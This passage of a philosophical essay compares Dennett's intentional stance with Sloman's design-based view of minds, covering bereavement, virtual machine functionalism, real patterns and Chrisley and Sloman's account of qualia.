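In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied that each of these beliefs would commit the boy to other things. If he really thought that a quarter was worth 23 cents, he should be willing to sell one for 23 cents. But the boy may not act consistently with any of these beliefs. Dennett concluded that there may be no belief that captures the error, and that we would then have to explain it by how the boy's calculation goes wrong. This is plausible for a muddled child, but less so for stable errors. A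 gambler who expects red after a run of black will bet on it, give his reason and do the same next week, so we can say exactly what he believes even though it is irrational.

Stich also denied that natural selection always favours true beliefs. An animal that fell ill once after eating a berry may avoid all such berries for life. It may be wrong about nearly all of them, but avoiding them does it little harm and might save it from poison. This weakens Dennett's use of evolution to support the assumption of optimal design.

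Stich and Sloman disagree about what to put in place of rationality. Stich proposed that we understand others by their similarity to ourselves, by asking what we would believe in their position. Dennett doubted that this avoids theory. If he imagines that he is a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what he knows about suspension bridges. Similarly, imagining that we are flies will not tell us much about flies. Sloman's proposal, which explains a mind by its architecture, does not have this limit, because that architecture can be quite unlike ours. But it requires knowledge that Stich's does not, which nobody has about a stranger on a bus.

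### The bereaved person

In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (1996), Ian Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin sought to explain why a grieving person keeps thinking about someone who has died even when she tries to think about something else. Applying this case to Sloman's dispute with Dennett goes beyond their work, since they did not use it to argue against Dennett.

From the intentional stance, we would say that the woman knows her husband is dead, knows that thinking about him will not bring him back, and wants to finish a piece of work by Friday. She ought to attend to the work, but every few minutes she finds herself thinking about him again. Following Dennett's procedure, we would first look for a missing belief or desire. Perhaps she has not fully accepted that he is dead, or she wants to remember him more than she wants to finish. Either may be true of some mourners,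 but this woman arranged the funeral, and she sincerely wishes she could concentrate.

In Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin's account, a person can deliberate about only a few things at a time, while many other processes keep generating new motives in response to what she sees, hears and remembers. A filter has to protect her attention by keeping most of these motives out. Each motive has a degree of "insistence", their term for its power to get through the filter, and the filter's threshold can rise when she is doing something important. The mind has to set the insistence quickly and crudely, because a careful assessment would take up the attention that the filter protects.

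Years of living with her husband have left the woman with many motives, habits and expectations that involve him, spread through many parts of her mind. They do not disappear when she learns of his death. The sound of a key in the door still produces a motive to greet him, and it is insistent enough to get her attention. Meta-management may let her notice that her attention has left her work and return to it, but it cannot switch off the processes that generate the motives. Sloman and his co-authors called this partial loss of control "perturbance". On their account, mourning takes a long time because the mind has to reorganise the widespread structures that made up the attachment.

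Dennett could accept all of this. In 1971 he observed that when a person becomes too unpredictable from the intentional stance, we may fall back on something like the design stance, giving the example of an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what he is told. But the bereaved woman does not fit this description well, because we still treat her as a rational agent and nothing in her has broken. The mechanism that interrupts her work with thoughts of her husband would also interrupt it if her child screamed in the next room. One account of the design explains both interruptions, while Dennett would explain her response to the scream from the intentional stance and then change stance to explain the thoughts of her husband. The single account seems the better explanation, and it supports Sloman's third step.

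It supports the fourth step less clearly. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin describe motives with content, such as the woman's motive to greet her husband, and we can recognise that content only because greeting him was sensible when the key turned in the door. Dennett could say that they have used the intentional stance to name the parts of their design. Sloman could answer that the motive gets its content from its history and its effects, including some that make no sense now. Either way, the analysis needs a background of mostly intelligible behaviour, but the woman need not be rational about her loss.

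If the filter works as they describe, thoughts of the dead should intrude less during demanding work and return when it ends. We could test this, but we would expect the same result if there were no filter and grief merely competed with other things for attention.

### How people understand each other

People explain one another without having studied philosophy or AI, and Dennett holds that they do it by adopting the intentional stance. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird gives two examples in *Dennett's Ark*, a review for the London Review of Books. When an ape makes the signs for "water" and "bird", we naturally suppose that she is using language creatively, and when Margaret Thatcher tells us that making money is no sin, we suppose that she knows what she is talking about. He says we treat others as rational agents with beliefs, desires and mental representations of the world.

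Sloman holds that infants are born with an evolved tendency to assume a rough architecture in other people, with something like percepts, wants and decisions that affect one another. They would not have to work this out from behaviour or be able to put it into words. Johnson-Laird's mention of mental representations shows how easily the two views are confused, since saying that someone has representations is already a claim about what is inside the mind.

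Sloman conceded that the two views lead to largely the same predictions. We should expect this, because a creature whose percepts, wants and decisions work together properly will mostly act as a rational agent would. He also conceded that Dennett's later books rely less on the intentional stance. *Kinds of Minds*, for example, distinguishes Skinnerian creatures from Popperian ones by how they find an action, though both may sometimes find the same one.

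Ordinary language gives Sloman some support. We say that people are distracted, tempted, obsessed or in a mood, and we expect a tired man to put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. We make such predictions about how minds go wrong without first deciding that the person is rational. But adults have had decades to learn to make them, so they are weak evidence of what an infant assumes.

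Sloman thought that experiments might settle the question. *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), by György Gergely and colleagues, gives Dennett limited support. The researchers repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one, then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump as before than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way did not show this difference. The first group seems to have expected the circle to take the most efficient route to its goal.

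An infant who assumed a rough architecture might expect the same, if the architecture included a goal and some way of choosing a path to it. To separate the two views, researchers would have to test whether infants expect particular kinds of failure. They might show infants a woman who has always fetched a toy from one box. She sees someone move the toy to another box, but a loud noise distracts her as she reaches for it. An infant who expects only rational action should be surprised if the woman reaches into the old box. If infants expected this slip only when she was distracted, and could not have learned about such slips before, that would be evidence for Sloman's view.

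## Are mental states working parts of a mind, or patterns that a stance reveals?

When Sloman argues against assuming rationality, he treats a belief as whatever plays a certain causal role in an architecture. His argument therefore requires the architecture to have states that really cause things. A critic may say that the only real causes in a computer are electrical and that describing anything else in it as a cause is just a way of talking. Sloman answered by distinguishing three kinds of machine, and a chess program illustrates the distinction.

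The *physical machine* is the computer on the desk, with its processor, memory and changing voltages. A physicist could describe all of it without mentioning a bishop. The *mathematical machine* is the program considered as an abstract structure, like a grammar or a number. We can prove things about it, perhaps that it will find a mate in two whenever there is one, but it does nothing and has no location or date. The *running virtual machine* is the program as it runs. It starts when someone begins a game and stops when they quit, and while running it stores positions, detects threats to its king and abandons lines of search. Sloman did not limit the term "virtual machine" to software that imitates a whole computer, so an email program counts as one while it is running.

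Sloman argued that running virtual machines are real because they make things happen. When a chess program detects a threat to its king, this causes it to search for a defence. The move it finds then changes the picture on the screen or, if the computer controls a robot arm, the position of a wooden piece. Sloman held that the mind is a machine of this kind running on the brain. If so, a decision or a pang of jealousy is as real as the program's detection of a threat, and can have effects in the same way. The claim about chess programs is much easier to accept than the claim about minds, and does not depend on it.

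Events in a running virtual machine need not show in its behaviour. A chess program may use its opponent's time to examine a queen sacrifice, find a flaw in it and reject it. If somebody unplugs the computer a second later, no move will reflect this, but a programmer with the right debugging tools could have watched it happen. Sloman developed this view of the mind with the philosopher Ron Chrisley, and they call it "virtual machine functionalism" in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016). Functionalists hold that what makes something a pain or a belief is what it does, whatever it is made of. Chrisley and Sloman add that a mind can have many such states at once, some of them inside others.

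### Do physical causes leave virtual ones any work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed the best-known objection to causes of this sort. Suppose every movement of the robot arm has a complete physical cause in the currents that drive its motors, and those currents have complete physical causes too. The detection of a threat then seems to cause nothing, like a car's shadow, which moves with the car but doesn't push anything.

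Sloman replied that to say one event caused another is largely to say what would have happened if things had been different. If the program had not detected the threat, it would have carried on with its attack. Engineers work hard to keep statements like this true. An operating system may move the record of the position to another part of memory during a game, and the threat will still lead to the defence. A programmer who wants a better defence changes the rule for evaluating threats and leaves the circuits alone.

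Such statements are not quite enough to establish a cause. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, yet barometers do not cause storms. We can test for a cause by changing one thing and seeing whether the other changes. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not bring rain, but if a programmer deletes the record of the threat, the program stops defending against that threat.

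Kim could answer that deleting the record is a physical change, so physical events still do all the causing. But the same reasoning would show that poverty never causes crime, since every burglary also has a complete physical cause. Few people want to give up causes like poverty, and Sloman needs to show only that mental events qualify as causes at least as well as poverty does.

### Is Dennett a realist?

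In 2008, Sloman complained that Dennett wrongly describes virtual machines as useful fictions, or likens them to a centre of mass. A chair's centre of mass is a point we calculate from how the chair's matter is arranged. It may lie in the empty space under the seat, and nobody can remove or repair it.

Dennett gave Sloman some grounds for the complaint. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett called a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction and argued that a self is the same sort of thing. But that essay is about selves, and his account of consciousness relies on habits of reacting, which are not fictions. In *Consciousness Explained*, he described a virtual machine as a set of regularities that a program imposes on hardware, giving it a huge number of these habits, and proposed that human consciousness is such a machine running on the brain. Dennett and Densmore (1999) defended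 this way of explaining consciousness in *The Virtues of Virtual Machines* against Paul Churchland, who preferred to explain it by neural networks.

Dennett compared mainly beliefs to centres of gravity, and he denied that the comparison made beliefs fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he noted that philosophers disagree even about whether centres of gravity are real. Fred Dretske, for example, thought they were, because the earth's combined pull on all the parts of the moon acts through a point. Dennett thought it more important that some abstract objects are useful. As a contrast, he invented "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody can use it to predict anything.

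To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six versions of a simple bar code. Each began as ten rows in which ten black dots alternated with ten blanks, and a program then added a different amount of noise. The bars are obvious with a little noise but gone at 50 per cent. A complete list of the dots describes any version exactly. Except at 50 per cent noise, a shorter description that gives the bar code and then the exceptions is also exact. In Dennett's view, a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description than the complete list, whether or not anybody has found it.

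Dennett thought that ascribing beliefs takes advantage of patterns. His example was the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Shapes on the grid can form a computer that plays chess. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the grid's future cell by cell, but this would take an enormous amount of time. Someone who realises that the computer is playing chess can instead predict its moves by taking the intentional stance, which is fallible but saves most of the work.

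Dennett's view is a kind of realism, because the pattern is there even if nobody notices it. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, defended this view against Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. They took him to hold that, strictly speaking, nobody has beliefs, and objected that beliefs a creature doesn't really have can't help it survive. Dennett replied that the same reasoning would imply that nothing really has a centre of gravity, and so that a low one can't help keep a sailboat from capsizing.

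Dennett came to regret two labels for his position. Stich noted in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, his commentary for the 1988 symposium, that Dennett had begun to use "instrumentalism" about ten years earlier and now considered it a tactical error. Dennett replaced it with "mild realism", but by 1993 he thought that this had been a tactical mistake too. He refused to choose another label until specialists in ontology could agree about easier cases, such as smiles and opportunities. Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how far *Real Patterns* is committed to realism, and proposed a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern if a short program could interpret the system as having it.

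Dennett and Sloman differ in where they look for beliefs. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) contrasts Dennett's view that beliefs are patterns in people's observable behaviour with "strong" realism, the view that they are internal states that cause actions. Sloman is a strong realist in this sense. The paper finds too little reason to accept strong realism, or to think that everyday talk about the mind commits us to it. Wallace also reads Dennett as treating beliefs as patterns, in a believer's dispositions to behave.

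In *Brainstorms*, Dennett describes a programmer who remarked that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true, and useful to anyone playing against the program, but the habit resulted from many other features working together. A designer who searched the running program for a state representing a rule to that effect would not find one.

Dennett did not deny that minds have working parts. In 1993, he agreed wholeheartedly that sensory experiences are real states of the brain. But he doubted that we could pick out beliefs one at a time, as a mechanic can pick out a spark plug. If a surgeon could install the belief that snow is white in someone who had never heard of winter, the patient might say "snow is white" but could not tell snow from bubble gum. Dennett concluded that the patient would not really believe that snow is white.

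Sloman could accept this, because he too held that a state gets its content from its role in a larger system. So for virtual machines, at least, the complaint about fictions is mostly a matter of emphasis. But the two do disagree about beliefs. *Real Patterns* allows that two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to show which is right. Sloman would expect facts about the person's architecture to settle the question. The program that brings its queen out early suggests that Dennett is right about some beliefs. But other mental states seem to be particular events, as when a program considers a sacrifice and drops it, whether or not they form part of any pattern in behaviour.

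### Dennett's case against qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how a red patch looks to the person seeing it. Many philosophers think that a complete account of what a mind does would leave them out, which makes them a hard test for the view that the mind is a virtual machine. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett argued that nothing has the four properties attributed to qualia: they are supposed to be ineffable (we cannot fully describe them to others), intrinsic (they do not depend on how they relate to anything else), private (nobody else can inspect them), and immediately known to the person who has them.

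One of Dennett's examples concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to love the coffee they taste for a living and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed, while Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him. Either could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase so slowly that his memory of it changed too. If he cannot tell by introspection, he does not have infallible knowledge of whether his qualia have changed. Blind tastings or a study of his nerves might provide evidence, but then other people could know something about his qualia that he does not.

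Dennett used the example of beer to question whether tastes are intrinsic. A drinker who hated beer at first and now enjoys it may have come to like the same taste, or beer may now taste different to him. If his enjoyment is part of how the beer tastes, then the taste depends on his reactions and is not intrinsic.

Dennett used an experiment with a guitar to argue against the idea that experiences are ineffable. The open bottom string seems to make a single, indescribable sound. If you touch the string lightly at its midpoint and pluck it, you hear a note an octave higher. When you then pluck the open string again, you may hear that higher note within the original sound, which you can now partly describe.

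The case of the coffee tasters is the least conclusive of these. A defender of qualia can say that only Chase's memory is at fault and that he knows full well how the coffee tastes now. Dennett could ask what this knowledge consists of if it does not help Chase tell whether the coffee tastes the same as it did last year. The defender may answer that knowing how something tastes now was never supposed to help with that comparison.

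### What is left of qualia

Sloman and Chrisley accept that nothing has all four properties, but they do not conclude that qualia don't exist. They set out their alternative in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), and the 2016 paper, which is mainly Chrisley's work, defends it. Ancient people had a mistaken theory of gold, but their theory was still about gold. Chrisley and Sloman think we may be wrong about qualia in the same way.

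On their theory, a perceptual system creates many intermediate structures between, for example, light reaching the eye and the judgement that there is a cup on the table. The system overwrites some of these structures immediately and uses others only to control fast movements. But some architectures let a system attend to a few of these structures and distinguish changes in the world from changes in itself. Qualia are properties of the virtual machine states that give rise to our thoughts and talk about qualia.

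The philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that we are aware of anything of this kind. He predicted that if you look at a tree and try to attend to your experience, you will find only more features of the tree. Chrisley and Sloman disagree. While reading from a screen, you can notice that only the detail near the point you are looking at is legible, and that the legible area moves with your eyes. That is not a feature of the screen. If you wiggle your lower eyelid with a finger while looking at the tree, you can also notice motion that you do not attribute to the tree. These examples make Harman's prediction look doubtful, though Chrisley and Sloman do not claim that they refute him.

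Another objection is that Chrisley and Sloman have changed the subject, since "qualia" simply means qualities that are private, ineffable and so on. They answer that the word refers to whatever causes and regulates our use of it. Something also causes people to talk about mermaids, which do not exist, so they add that the causes must be unified enough to count as one sort of thing. Their dispute with Dennett is therefore partly empirical. They admit that research may show that the causes of our talk about qualia are not unified enough, in which case they would agree with him that qualia do not exist.

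### Why the robots would be puzzled

Chrisley and Sloman still have to explain why qualia seem private and ineffable if they are not. A robot's meta-management might sort the robot's internal states into kinds through a self-organising process. The robot could learn the word "red" from tomatoes that everyone can see, but nobody could point to its internal states to teach it words for them. Its concepts of those states would get their meaning only from one another and from the history that produced them. A second robot with an identical design and history would have its own concepts, which would apply only to its own states.

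The first robot therefore has thoughts about its experiences that it cannot share, and may well conclude that the experiences themselves are private and ineffable. Chrisley and Sloman consider this a mistake, because the states are part of a virtual machine that other people could in principle observe. But the mistake is natural for something with this design, so they expect such robots to puzzle over consciousness much as we do. A robot that had learned to talk from human books would be poor evidence for this prediction, because it could have learned the puzzle from us.

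The same reasoning leads them to reject the old question of whether what looks red to you might look green to someone else whose mind works in exactly the same way. They think the question is grammatical but makes no sense, like asking whether two places are the same when their frames of reference are moving relative to each other. They allow that an outside observer could compare the two people's virtual machine states. Someone who believes in traditional qualia will say that this comparison leaves out what she was asking about. They have explained why she would think so, but they haven't shown that she is wrong.

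They end with the odd possibility that research will show that humans lack the unified states "qualia" would have to refer to, while engineers build robots that have them. The robots would then have qualia that humans lack. Some robot philosophers might still insist that only their human forerunners had qualia, because robots are not biological.

### Beyond heterophenomenology

Dennett's method for studying experience is *heterophenomenology*. A researcher collects what people say about their experiences and treats it as evidence of how things seem to them, without assuming it is true. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett compared the researcher to an anthropologist studying people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologist can record everything they believe about Feenoman without believing it too, and then investigate what causes their beliefs.

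In 1993 Dennett described the method as what scientists already do with tuberculosis or hurricanes. They catalogue what happens, here including brain scans as well as reports, before trying to explain it. He would accept whatever the philosopher Thomas Nagel wanted to say about his own experience, except that Nagel was infallible about it or that it was ineffable in principle. His slogan was "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything." He argued that anyone who rejects this must allow for zombies, which are physically and behaviourally just like us but not conscious. He compared them to "zagnets", which are physically identical to magnets but are not really magnets. The comparison will not persuade Nagel, who thinks that consciousness differs from magnetism in this respect.

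Chrisley and Sloman call their approach an "ontologically conservative" heterophenomenology. They too doubt that experiences have the properties people report, but they allow that people may be misdescribing something real. In *What kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness?*, Sloman (2003) called for going beyond Dennett's method by taking the designer stance. He thought that knowing which architectures are possible would help researchers ask more precise questions about what the experiences might be.

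Everyone who understands a spoken language, for example, processes speech at several levels, from raw sound through syllables and grammar to meaning, but only expert linguists are aware of them all. Heterophenomenologists can record that linguists report more than other people do. A designer would also ask what a mind needs to gain access to another level, and whether there are levels no amount of training could reach.

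Dennett asked questions like this himself. When a bar that is red at the top and green at the bottom crosses a person's blind spot, the person sees a complete bar but cannot say where the colours meet. Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran thought that the brain fills in the missing part. Dennett suggested that the brain may merely conclude that the bar is complete, without representing a boundary anywhere. There would then be no fact about where the person sees the boundary, just as there is no fact about whether Falstaff had a sister. He proposed testing this by looking for effects that could occur only if the brain had filled in the missing region point by point.
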